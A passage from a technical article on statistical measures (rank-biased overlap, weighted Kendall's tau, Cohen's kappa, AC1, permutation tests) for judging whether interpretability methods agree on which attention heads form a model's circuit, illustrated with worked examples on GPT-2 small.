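RBO also has no fixed value for unrelated rankings, which makes results difficult to interpret, as Dragnev points out in a student research poster from Delft University of Technology. When both methods rank the same n components, the expected RBO of two random rankings is (1 − pⁿ)/(n(1 − p)). With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this is 0.07 for p = 0.9 and 0.33 for p = 0.98. With 16 heads, as in Rai and Ganguly's classifier, it is 0.51 even for p = 0.9. An RBO of 0.5 would therefore be well above chance in GPT-2 small but no better than chance in the classifier.

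RBO also requires a choice about how to treat ties. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) explain that the original definition gives all tied items the top rank of their group, as in sports. They develop two versions that treat a tie as uncertainty about the true order. One averages the overlap over every possible order of the tied items, and suits comparisons against a reference such as activation patching. The other corrects for the information that ties remove, and suits comparisons between two methods when neither is the reference. They also confirm that breaking ties by an arbitrary label inflates RBO, as it inflates rho.

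Unlike rho, RBO can compare lists that share only some of their items. This helps when a paper publishes only its top-ranked heads, although the user then has to estimate the agreement lower in the rankings or report bounds on it.

### Weighted Kendall's tau

Another approach keeps Kendall's comparison of pairs but gives some pairs more weight. Corsi and Urbano mention a version by Vigna. Let s be 1 for a pair of components that both methods put in the same order and −1 for a pair in reversed order. Then

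weighted tau = Σ(w · s) / Σw

where w is the weight of the pair and the sums run over all pairs. A common weight is 1/r₁ + 1/r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the ranks of the two components. The pair in 1st and 2nd place then has a weight of 1.5, while the pair in 101st and 102nd place has a weight of about 0.02.

The user has to choose the weighting function and which method's ranks to put into it. If one method is the reference, its ranks are the natural choice. Otherwise the user can compute the coefficient once with each method's ranks and average the two results.

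The next table applies all these measures to the three constructed cases. Values that depend on random orderings are expected values.

| Constructed case | Rho | Tau | Weighted tau | Overlap at 10 | Overlap at 20 | RBO, p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same top 20, rest random | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 100% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Places 1–10 and 11–20 swapped | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0% | 100% | 0.25 |
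| Agreement on early and late halves only | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 14% | 28% | 0.14 |

Weighted tau is still 0.91 when the top-10 circuits share no heads, because adding the two reciprocal ranks still gives a lot of weight to pairs of one important and one unimportant head. Multiplying them instead lowers the value to 0.73. When the goal is to find a circuit, overlap at the intended k is easier to interpret than either version of weighted tau.

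### The measures side by side

Whether this choice matters depends on the data. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, report rho, tau and RBO for the same comparisons. Training data attribution methods score training documents, not model components, by how much they contributed to a model's output, but the statistical problem is the same. Schoenegger and Roth compare 12 methods, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. They use seven base models fine-tuned on five datasets, with 1,000 documents per combination. They compute each measure for each test case and then average the results.

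On all three measures, methods of different kinds agree little, and only the embedding methods agree strongly among themselves. Schoenegger and Roth also sort the 12 methods into clusters by each measure and correlate the clusterings from different models and datasets. Two clusterings based on rho correlate at 0.61 on average. A clustering based on rho and one based on RBO correlate at 0.57, so also changing the measure makes little difference. But clusters only show which methods resemble each other most, so the measures could still give quite different values for a particular pair of methods.

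Schoenegger and Roth argue that one method may be able to replace another even if their rank correlation is low. For each test case, they train a small classifier that takes the difference between one method's scores for two documents and predicts which document the other method will rank higher. The predictions are accurate for some pairs of gradient-based methods whose average rank correlation is close to zero.

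The classifier's high accuracy is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the classifier learns a separate weight for each test case. The weight can be negative, so the classifier can predict a reversed ranking as well as a matching one. An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a tau of about 0.5 or −0.5. High accuracy with an average tau near zero therefore suggests that the two methods agree on some test cases and rank in opposite orders on others. Before substituting one method for the other, a researcher would need to know which cases are reversed.

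## Turning scores into circuits and computing Cohen's kappa

Some of the overlap between two top-k lists is due to chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Kappa compares circuits, so the first step is to choose a cut-off rule to turn the scores into circuits.

### Choosing the cut-off

A researcher can fix the size of the circuit, fix a minimum score, or look for the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness.

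Fixing the size means taking the k highest-scoring components under each method. This needs only the two orderings, so the methods' units don't matter, and it makes the circuits equally large. But k may not suit the behaviour. If only five heads have a real effect and k is 20, the other 15 places in each circuit go to heads that score close to zero, and the two circuits will differ in heads that have no real effect.

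With a minimum score, the circuit's size depends on the scores. In the table of six components in the first section, a minimum of 0.25 selects heads 1 to 4 under method A and heads 1, 2 and 4 under method B. But methods can share a minimum only if a score of 0.25 means the same thing under each, so their units must match. Even with the same units, a method that overstates every effect could produce a larger circuit than another method with an identical ranking.

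To reach a target faithfulness, the researcher adds components in order of score until the circuit recovers, for example, 90% of the model's performance. A method that ranks one indispensable head 60th will need at least 60 heads, so the circuit's size also reflects the quality of the ranking. This procedure finds the smallest circuit that follows the ranking. A smaller one may exist, but 144 heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, which is too many to test.

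Faithfulness can also fall as the circuit grows, since the next component may work against the behaviour. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, describes the same problem in algorithms that choose a classifier's input variables. The classifier's error does not fall steadily as the algorithm adds variables, so stopping at the first low point can miss a much better set. The alternative is to run the selection to the end and pick the size afterwards.

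Circuit sizes can vary widely when performance determines them. Mahale set the size of each circuit using a threshold on an evaluation metric. Of the 7,561 resulting circuits, 33% had 10 connections and 27% had 10,000. The threshold explained only 4% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size, while the combination of ablation type and corruption explained 79%. In more than half of the settings, no circuit met the threshold. This happened in 0.3% of settings when the metric was comprehensiveness (how much the model loses without the circuit) and 78% when it was sufficiency (how well the circuit does alone).

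These size differences also affected which layers the circuits seemed to lie in. Mahale classified each circuit by whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two circuits chosen at random fell into different classes 57% of the time, but only 27% of the time if they were the same size. Part of this drop occurs because circuits with 5,000 or more connections all fell into one class. Even so, the drop is a good reason to use a fixed k when comparing two methods. The size each method needs to reach a target faithfulness is still worth reporting separately.

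### The two-by-two table

Here is a constructed example. Two methods each select 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and 12 heads are in both circuits.

| | In B's circuit | Not in B's circuit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In A's circuit | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not in A's circuit | 8 | 116 | 124 |
| Total | 20 | 124 | 144 |

The observed agreement is the fraction of heads on which the methods make the same decision, (12 + 116)/144 = 0.889. Most of this agreement comes from the 116 heads that neither method selected. Even a method that selected no heads would agree with method A on 124 of the 144 heads, or 0.861.

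The expected agreement is what the methods would reach on average if each still selected 20 heads but method B chose its heads at random. Both would select a given head with probability (20/144)², and both would leave it out with probability (124/144)². The sum is 0.019 + 0.742 = 0.761. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the methods achieve:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.889 − 0.761) / (1 − 0.761) = 0.54

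Kappa is 1 for identical circuits, 0 on average for unrelated ones, and negative for circuits that overlap less than expected by chance. The Jaccard index of the same two circuits is 12/28 = 0.43.

### A shorter formula for circuits of equal size

When both circuits have k components, kappa depends only on m/k and k/n. The methods disagree on 2(k − m) components, so the observed rate of disagreement is 2(k − m)/n. The rate expected by chance is 2(k/n)(1 − k/n). Kappa equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement, which simplifies to

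kappa = (m/k − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

Here m/k is the fraction of each circuit that the methods share, and k/n is the fraction that two random circuits would share on average. In the example, kappa is (0.600 − 0.139)/(1 − 0.139) = 0.54.

If k is a small part of n, the correction is small and kappa is close to m/k. In Zhang and Wang's results for GPT-2 small, attribution patching and activation patching shared 8 of their top 10 heads and 19 of their top 20, which gives kappas of 0.79 and 0.94. The lowest possible kappa also depends on k and n. Two 20-head circuits that share no heads have a kappa of −0.16 in this model, and kappa can reach −1 only if each circuit contains half of the components.

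Kuncheva arrived at the same quantity from a different starting point. Her index for two sets of equal size is

(mn − k²) / (k(n − k))

which is the formula above with its numerator and denominator multiplied by nk. She wanted an index that rises with the overlap, has limits that don't depend on n or k, and has a constant value for random sets. So she took the observed overlap minus the expected overlap and divided it by the maximum overlap minus the expected overlap. The maximum is k. For the expected overlap, imagine painting the k components of one circuit black and then drawing k components at random. On average, k²/n of them are black, or 2.8 heads in the example.

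The phi coefficient also gives the same value. Phi is the Pearson correlation between two lists in which 1 means that a component is in the circuit and 0 means that it is not. For circuits of sizes a and b,

phi = (mn − ab) / √[a(n − a) · b(n − b)]

and when a and b both equal k, this becomes Kuncheva's index. Ranking a list of ones and zeros just replaces them with two other numbers, so phi is also the Spearman correlation of the two lists. For circuits of equal size, kappa is therefore what rho becomes when the researcher replaces every score with a yes or a no.

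### Kappa and the Jaccard index

Like the top-k overlap, the Jaccard index rises with circuit size by chance alone. Kuncheva illustrates this with two made-up rankings of ten items. The table shows both statistics for the top k items of her rankings.

| k | Shared items | Jaccard | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
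| 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

At k = 9 the Jaccard index is at its highest, but any two sets of nine items out of ten share at least eight. The two rankings leave out different items, so their sets overlap as little as possible. Kappa has the same value at k = 9 as at k = 1 because it treats inclusion and exclusion alike. For very large circuits, kappa mostly measures whether the methods agree about the least important components.

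Two pairs of circuits can therefore have the same Jaccard index but quite different kappas. The 20-head circuits in the constructed example have a Jaccard index of 0.43 and a kappa of 0.54. Two 70-head circuits that share 42 heads also have a Jaccard index of 0.43, but their kappa is only 0.22, because two random circuits of that size would share 34 heads on average.

A published Jaccard index J can be converted to kappa if the two circuits are the same size, because the shared fraction m/k is then 2J/(1 + J). Li and Subramani's two methods had a Jaccard index of 0.23 for circuits of the same task. If each circuit contained 10% of the model's components, kappa would be about 0.30. This is a rough estimate because 0.23 is an average and the circuits may not have been exactly that size.

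Circuits made of connections overlap very little by chance. Two random circuits of 200 connections in GPT-2 small have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.003. The average in Mahale's study was 0.14, about 45 times higher, but Mahale warns that this is not very impressive. When chance overlap is close to zero, the circuits from two methods can overlap far more than chance and still contain mostly different connections.

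### More than two circuits

With several methods, a researcher can compute kappa for every pair. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, offer a single number instead, which also allows the sets to differ in size. They list five properties that a measure of agreement between sets should have:

- It covers any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes.
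- It falls as the selection of individual items becomes more variable.
- Its limits do not depend on the number of items or the sizes of the sets.
- It reaches its maximum when all the sets are identical, and only then.
- Its expected value is constant for random sets.

None of the 15 published measures they checked had all five properties. The Jaccard index lacks only the correction for chance, and Kuncheva's index lacks only a definition for sets of unequal size.

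Their own measure starts from the individual components. Suppose there are M circuits, and a fraction p of them contain a given component. The variance of that component's selection is

s² = M/(M − 1) · p(1 − p)

which is zero if all the circuits contain the component or none do. The measure is then

1 − (average s² over all n components) / [(k̄/n)(1 − k̄/n)]

where k̄ is the average circuit size. The denominator is the variance they expect from random selection.

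Suppose three methods each select 20 of 144 heads. Ten heads are in all three circuits, six are in exactly two and 18 are in just one. The 24 heads in the last two groups each have a variance of 1/3, so the average variance over all 144 heads is 8/144 = 0.056. Dividing by 0.120 and subtracting from 1 gives 0.54. This matches the earlier kappa because the three pairs of circuits share 12 heads on average. Nogueira and colleagues prove that for sets of equal size, their measure is the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs.

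However, the average can hide differences between pairs of methods that the matrix of pairwise kappas shows. The average would also be 0.54 if two of the methods selected identical circuits and each shared only eight heads with the third, giving kappas of 1, 0.30 and 0.30. If the identical circuits came from zero and mean ablation, and the other from weight analysis, the low values would be the important ones.

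Nogueira and colleagues also prove that their measure equals Fleiss' kappa, an existing statistic for several raters, when there are only two categories. This gives them confidence intervals and a test of whether two algorithms are equally stable. The intervals and the test assume that the sets are independent draws from one process. That is reasonable for one method applied to many samples of prompts, but three or four hand-picked methods are not a random sample.

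In *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, Nogueira and Brown (2016) recommended Pearson's correlation, which for membership decisions is phi. Brown has since written that the 2018 article supersedes all the results in that paper.

### The ceiling for unequal sizes

Two circuits of different sizes can't be identical, so their kappa can't reach 1. For circuits of sizes a and b,

kappa = 2(mn − ab) / [a(n − b) + b(n − a)]

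The largest possible m is the size of the smaller circuit. Suppose one method selects 10 of the 144 heads and another selects 40, including all of those 10. Then kappa is 2(1,440 − 400)/(1,040 + 5,360) = 0.325, the highest value possible for circuits of these sizes. A reader who saw only this value might conclude that the methods disagree about which heads matter, although they may rank the heads identically and differ only in how many they select.

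The maximum kappa falls quickly as the two circuits' sizes diverge. For a 10-head circuit inside a larger one, the maximum is 0.63 if the larger circuit has 20 heads and 0.11 if it has 80. For a circuit of 10 connections inside one of 200, as in the example from Mahale's study in the first section, it is 0.09.

The other coefficients also have ceilings. For the circuits of 10 and 40 heads, phi can be at most 0.44, the Jaccard index 0.25, and the measure from Nogueira and colleagues 0.274. The Nogueira measure is lower than Cohen's kappa because it calculates chance agreement from the average circuit size, 25. With two circuits, it reduces to Scott's pi. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that Scott's pi assumes both raters choose a category at the same rate, while Cohen's kappa allows the rates to differ.

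This assumption matters when one circuit is much larger than the other. Nogueira and colleagues designed their measure to average 0 for random sets, but it averages −0.08 for two random circuits with sizes fixed at 10 and 40, while Cohen's kappa averages exactly 0. The difference shrinks as the number of circuits grows, so Cohen's kappa is the better choice for a single pair of methods.

Cutting both rankings at the same k avoids the ceiling. If one method produces only a set, as some forms of mask learning do, the researcher can cut the other method's ranking to the same size.

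Kappa at a single k is rarely enough, though. In the previous section's constructed case, where method B swaps places 1 to 10 with places 11 to 20, kappa is −0.07 at k = 10, 0.63 at k = 15 and 1 at k = 20. A plot of kappa against k would show the whole pattern. Real curves can be uneven too. Kuncheva ran one selection algorithm ten times to identify spam from 57 e-mail features. With a precise enough estimate of the error, all ten runs picked the frequency of the dollar sign first, but agreement dipped right after. As with top-k overlap, researchers should choose the k for the main kappa value they report before seeing the curve.

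Sometimes the sizes can't be matched, for instance when two published circuits come without scores. Flight and Julious (2015), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, recommend then considering the maximum attainable kappa along with the raw agreement. If the circuits of 10 and 40 heads shared eight heads, kappa would be 0.235 out of a possible 0.325, or 72% of the maximum. It is best to report both kappa and its percentage of the maximum, because the percentage alone hides the difference in size, which is itself a disagreement about how many heads the behaviour depends on.

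### The prevalence paradox

Kappa was designed to measure agreement between people who sort cases into categories, such as doctors making diagnoses. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) discusses two paradoxes that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. Kappa can be low despite high observed agreement if nearly all cases fall into one category. For the same observed agreement, it can also be higher when the two raters use the categories at different rates.

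Both occur with circuits, where most components are labeled "not in the circuit". Different rates usually have only a small effect on kappa. In the example with two 20-head circuits, the methods disagree on 16 heads and kappa is 0.536. If the circuits instead had 28 and 12 heads, with the smaller inside the larger, the methods would still disagree on 16 heads and share 12, but kappa would be 0.547.

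The effect of prevalence is much larger, and it has led statisticians to propose several replacements for kappa:

- *Positive and negative agreement.* Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on each category separately. Positive agreement is 2m/(a + b), which for equal sizes is just m/k. In the 12-of-20 example it is 0.60. Negative agreement applies the same calculation to the excluded heads and is 0.94.
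- *Prevalence-adjusted kappa.* This is twice the observed agreement minus 1, or 0.78 in the example. It amounts to setting the expected agreement at one half, whatever the size of the circuits.
- *Gwet's AC1.* This has the same form as kappa but sets the expected agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average rate of selection. In the example the expected agreement is 0.239 and AC1 is (0.889 − 0.239)/(1 − 0.239) = 0.85.
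- *The B-statistic.* This divides the sum of the squared counts of agreements by the value that sum would have if the methods agreed perfectly at their current sizes. For circuits of equal size, that is (12² + 116²)/(20² + 124²) = 0.86. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend it over kappa.

In the next table, the observed agreement stays at 0.889 while circuit size varies. The cases are constructed examples, each with 144 heads and two circuits of equal size.

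| k | Shared heads | Positive agreement | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1 | B-statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 | 64 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

As the circuits shrink, the fraction of heads they share falls, and so does kappa. The prevalence-adjusted kappa stays the same, while AC1 and the B-statistic rise slightly and are highest when the circuits have no heads in common.

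### Whether shared exclusions should count

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues for AC1 on the grounds that kappa treats every rating as if it could have produced agreement by chance. In Gwet's model, a rater either knows the right category or guesses, and only guesses can lead to chance agreement. When at least one rater guesses, the two agree half of the time. Gwet estimates the frequency of guessing as 4q(1 − q), which is 1 if the raters use both categories equally and close to 0 if they nearly always use the same one. Multiplying this estimate by one half gives AC1's expected agreement.

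For circuits of equal size, AC1's expected agreement, 2q(1 − q), equals the rate of disagreement expected from random selection under kappa. In the example, AC1's expected agreement is 0.239, which is 1 minus kappa's 0.761. As circuits get smaller, kappa's expected agreement approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0, so the two statistics diverge.

Gwet tests AC1 in simulations where 95% of cases belong to one category. When each rater guesses 5% of the time, kappa underestimates the true reliability by 32% to 39%, while AC1 is within 1% of it. When one rater guesses 20% of the time, kappa underestimates it by more than half and AC1 by about 2%. But the simulated raters follow Gwet's model, which assumes that every rating is correct unless it is a guess, so the results show that AC1 works well if that model is right.

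Gwet's model of chance fits circuits badly. Under that model, a guess puts a head in the circuit with probability one half, so guessing on every head would select around 72 of 144. But a method with k fixed at 20 always selects 20, however poor its scores are. Kappa's model of chance is a random circuit of the same size, which matches how the researcher builds the circuits.

Shared exclusions are also mostly unavoidable. Two circuits of 20 heads contain at most 40 different heads, so both must exclude at least 104 of the 144. For circuits of the same size, a larger model has even more shared exclusions. In a model with 1,188 components, such as Qwen3 4B, two 20-component circuits with nothing in common would have an AC1 of 0.97.

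An example that Gwet uses against kappa illustrates the same point. Two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative, and both classify 118 as positive. Rater A classifies two of the other seven as negative, and rater B classifies the remaining five as negative. Their observed agreement is 0.944, kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers the low kappa a failure, which may be fair if the purpose is to check that the raters do similar work. But if each rater's negatives were the components of a circuit, the two circuits would have no components in common, and a kappa near zero would be correct.

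Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, defend AC1 with real data. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomized individuals or whole communities. The observed agreement was 0.842, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881, and Zec and colleagues suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. The 0.842 must be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed, since AC1 can't be higher than the agreement it corrects. The three evaluators labeled four, zero and six trials "community". Together with the 0.842, these counts imply that only one trial got that label from more than one evaluator. Here too, kappa is low because the evaluators hardly agree on the rare category.

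So kappa is the better statistic for small circuits, and positive agreement is useful alongside it because it is easy to interpret. AC1 measures something different. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values can't be compared, so verbal labels designed for kappa don't apply to AC1. If a paper gives n, the two circuit sizes and m, readers can compute whichever statistic they prefer.

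Component type and depth can inflate kappa as they do rho, because kappa's random circuits are drawn without regard to either. None of these replacements fixes that. In another constructed example, two methods each select 20 of GPT-2 small's 156 components: all 12 MLP blocks and eight random heads. The expected kappa is 0.57, although the methods agree only that MLP blocks matter. Among the 144 heads alone, the expected kappa is 0. As with rho, the remedy is to compute kappa within each group, although in small groups it can take only a few values.

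### Kappa over test examples

Kappa can also measure whether two circuits behave alike, which is different from comparing their components. In an August 2026 preprint, Mahale ran circuits on test prompts for indirect object identification and recorded whether each circuit got each prompt right. On average, two circuits had the same result on 60% of the prompts, with a kappa of 0.015. The items in this two-by-two table are prompts, and the categories are "correct" and "incorrect". The Jaccard indices from the same study compare the circuits' connections.

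Either kind of agreement can occur without the other. Two circuits could use entirely different heads and still succeed and fail on the same prompts, giving a negative kappa over components and a kappa of 1 over prompts. Mahale computed the kappa over prompts to test whether the discovered circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, in which case their differences in structure would matter less. The kappa was 0.015, from which Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

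The low kappa is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Kappa was between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, but accuracy rose from 0.51 in the smallest circuits to 0.95. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections. If a correct result means preferring the right name to the wrong one, an accuracy of 0.51 is barely better than guessing. We shouldn't expect circuits that can't do the task to fail on the same prompts, so a kappa near zero is little evidence of whether working circuits share a mechanism.

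The prevalence problem also arises when two circuits are each right on 95% of the prompts, and here Gwet's objection is more persuasive. The circuits would agree on about 90% of the prompts even if their errors were unrelated, and kappa counts that much agreement as chance. But their shared correct answers are not luck, because they show that both circuits can do the task. Two small circuits, by contrast, leave out mostly the same heads whatever the methods have measured. For circuits this accurate, a low kappa means that their few errors fall on different prompts. They may still reach their many correct answers in the same way.

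## What a small number of components can show

Some comparisons involve few components, such as the 16 heads of Rai and Ganguly's jet classifier or the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small. With so few, two unrelated methods can easily produce a high rho or kappa by chance. The rho between two random orderings of n components has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.08 for 144 heads but 0.5 for five.

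### The shuffled baseline

A shuffled baseline shows how high a statistic can get by chance. The researcher keeps method A's scores in place, randomly reassigns method B's scores to the components and recomputes rho or kappa. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of the statistic for two unrelated methods. The p-value is the fraction of reassignments that give a value at least as extreme as the one observed.

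For a short list, a program can check every ordering, which makes the p-value exact. Four components have 4! = 24 orderings. One matches method A's ordering and one reverses it, so even perfect agreement has a two-sided p of 2/24, or 0.083. Five components have 120 orderings, so perfect agreement has a p of 2/120, or 0.017. The next highest rho is 0.9, which occurs when two neighbours in the ranking swap places. Four orderings give 0.9 and four give −0.9, so the p for 0.9 is 10/120, or 0.083, and only perfect agreement or perfect reversal is significant at the 5% level.

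A one-sided test counts only positive values of rho as extreme, which halves these p-values. Perfect agreement on four components then gives p = 0.042. A one-sided test is reasonable if the researcher fixed the sign convention of both methods beforehand, because a negative rho could then never count as agreement, but it is not reasonable to switch to one after seeing the result.

Ten components have 3.6 million orderings and 12 have 479 million, so for longer lists it's easier to draw a few thousand random shuffles. The real arrangement should count as one of them:

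p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme) / (1 + number of shuffles)

This prevents a p-value of zero, which would only mean that the researcher stopped shuffling too early.

Standard software often skips the shuffling and converts rho to a t-statistic, rho · √[(n − 2)/(1 − rho²)]. *Spearman correlation coefficient*, a tutorial for the Python library SciPy, compares this approximation with the exact test on seven liver samples with a rho of 0.7. The one-sided p is 0.040 by the approximation and 0.046 over all 5,040 pairings. The gap is much larger for a rho of 0.9 with five components, where the approximation gives a two-sided p of 0.037 and the exact value is 0.083. When rho is 1, the formula divides by zero and p comes out as 0, even for four components. According to SciPy's documentation, the default p-value is accurate only above 500 observations, which is more components than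 GPT-2 small has.

### What the shuffle tests

The null hypothesis of the shuffled test is that the two sets of scores are independent, which is stricter than a rho of zero. If two methods agree on half of the components and rank the other half in opposite orders, their scores are related but their overall correlation can still be zero. Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, drew samples of ten from a simulated population of this kind. A one-sided shuffled test at the 5% level found a positive correlation in 9.2% of the samples. When the points lay on a circle, where the true correlation is also zero, the rate was only 1.2%. With samples of 200, both rates were further from 5%, at 9.5% and 0.2%.

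They correct this by dividing rho by an estimate of its spread, both for the real data and for every shuffle. With samples of ten, this brought the two error rates to 5.7% and 5.1%. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of such tests, favours the same correction for ordinary correlations because the corrected test is still an exact test of independence.

The correction matters most when the data are a sample and the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the population it came from. A circuit comparison often covers every head in the model. In that case, the plain shuffle is adequate as long as the researcher concludes only that randomly reassigned scores would rarely agree this well.

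### Critical values for rho

The table shows how high rho has to be to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the largest sum of squared rank differences that still passes.

| n | Possible orderings | Smallest rho that passes | Largest Σd² that passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 24 | none | none |
| 5 | 120 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.886 | 4 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.738 | 22 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.648 | 58 |
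| 12 | 479,001,600 | 0.587 | 118 |
| 16 | about 2.1 × 10¹³ | 0.503 | 338 |

The rho values come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. Its columns give one-sided significance levels, so a two-sided 5% test uses the 0.025 column.

Published tables differ, and some contain errors. A University of Washington table gives 0.591 for n = 12, but without ties Σd² is always even, so rho can be 0.587 or 0.594 and nothing in between. The Island Geographer's *Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Significance Table* (2018) gives 1.000 as the 1% value for n = 4, although perfect agreement on four items has a p of 0.083. It also gives 0.829 as the 5% value for n = 6, although 42 of the 720 orderings are at least that extreme, which makes the exact two-sided p 0.058. None of these tables applies to scores with ties, for which the researcher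 has to shuffle the actual ranks.

Mechanistic Validity's framework counts any rho above 0.8 as strong convergence, regardless of the number of heads. With six heads, a rho of 0.829 would therefore count as strong even though it falls short of the 0.886 needed for significance at the 5% level. It is also a mistake to treat a rho that fails the test as evidence that the methods disagree, because with so few heads, two methods that agree fairly well will often score below 0.886.

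Testing each layer separately also makes a false positive more likely. If two unrelated methods score GPT-2 small's heads and a researcher tests all 12 layers at the 5% level, the chance that at least one layer shows significant agreement is about 46%.

### A confidence interval for rho

A p-value shows whether chance could explain the agreement, but not how strong the agreement is. For that, Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, propose a confidence interval. The calculation first stretches the scale so that values near 1 are further apart:

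z = ½ ln[(1 + rho)/(1 − rho)]

The 95% limits on this scale are

z ± 1.96 · √[(1 + rho²/2)/(n − 3)]

and each limit L converts back to a correlation as (e²ᴸ − 1)/(e²ᴸ + 1).

For a rho of 0.8, z is 1.099 and the numerator under the root is 1.32. With 12 components, the 95% margin is 1.96 · √(1.32/9) = 0.751, so the limits on the z scale are 0.348 and 1.849, which convert to correlations of 0.33 and 0.95. With 144 components, the margin is 0.190 and the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86. A rho of 0.8 on 12 components is significant even at the 1% level, but the true agreement could be anything from weak to nearly perfect. A rho of 0.5 on 12 components has an interval from −0.14 to 0.85, so the true correlation could be slightly negative or strongly positive.

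Bonett and Wright also calculate how many observations a given precision requires. For a rho of 0.8, an interval 0.3 wide requires 35 observations, one 0.2 wide requires 72, and one 0.1 wide requires 269. Lower correlations require more observations. An interval 0.2 wide around a rho of 0.5 requires 246, and GPT-2 small has only 156 components.

The interval is an approximation, and 12 components are fewer than Bonett and Wright tested. They simulated samples of 20 to 200 observations with true correlations of up to 0.95. The intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time for correlations up to 0.9, but coverage fell to 94.0% at a correlation of 0.95 with 20 observations. With six components and a rho of 0.8, the formula gives an interval of −0.20 to 0.98, which suggests that six components are too few. At a rho of 1 it gives no interval, because z is infinite.

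The simulations also assume that the two sets of scores could each be rescaled to make them jointly normal, so that the relationship is equally strong along the whole ranking. Importance scores often don't fit this assumption, for example when methods agree on a few strong heads and order the rest at random. The formula also treats the components as a random sample from a larger population. If the 12 heads are the whole layer, they aren't a sample, and the remaining uncertainty in that layer's rho comes from the choice of prompts. The interval is still a rough guide to how well the result might apply to other heads.

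### The few possible values of kappa

If two methods each select a circuit of three heads from 12, the circuits can share 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads, so kappa can only be −0.33, 0.11, 0.56 or 1. Mechanistic Validity treats a kappa above 0.6 as substantial agreement. At this size, only identical circuits can exceed that threshold.

The exact test for kappa requires no shuffling. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k components out of n. If method B picks its circuit at random, the probability that it shares exactly m components with method A's is

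C(k, m) · C(n − k, k − m) / C(n, k)

Twelve heads give C(12, 3) = 220 possible circuits of three heads. Of these, 27 share exactly two heads with method A's circuit and one is identical to it. The probability of sharing at least two heads by chance is therefore 28/220, or 13%, and the probability of an exact match is 1/220, or 0.5%. Only an exact match would be significant at the 5% level.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/C(n, k), where n is the number of components and k is the number in each circuit. With five components there are at most ten circuits of any given size, so even identical circuits can't reach significance at the 5% level. With six components, identical circuits of three components have a p-value of exactly 0.05.

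The next table compares this case with circuits of six heads out of 16.

| Shared heads | Kappa (n = 12, k = 3) | Chance of at least this overlap | Kappa (n = 16, k = 6) | Chance of at least this overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.33 | 100% | −0.60 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 62% | −0.33 | 97% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 13% | −0.07 | 78% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.20 | 39% |
| 4 | | | 0.47 | 9% |
| 5 | | | 0.73 | 0.8% |
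| 6 | | | 1.00 | 0.01% |

The larger sizes are those of Rai and Ganguly's classifier and candidate circuit. Only the sizes come from their study, because it doesn't contain two independently chosen circuits to compare. They selected six heads by ablation and then ran path patching on only those six, so path patching couldn't have selected any of the other ten.

Suppose another method did select six of the 16 heads. A random set of six would share at least four heads with the ablation circuit 9% of the time, so an overlap of four would be doubtful evidence of agreement. Just one more shared head would make the overlap hard to explain by chance.

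Rai and Ganguly point out that evaluating all 8,008 possible six-head circuits would give the exact rank of their circuit's AUC, but would take much more computing than the 200 random circuits they used. Eight of the 200 did at least as well as theirs, so the true proportion is roughly 2% to 8%. Overlap doesn't require such an estimate, because the formula covers all 8,008 circuits without running the model.

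### Leaving out one component

In a small model, one component can determine the result. A researcher can check for this by removing each component in turn, reranking the rest and recomputing rho. Here is a constructed example with eight heads.

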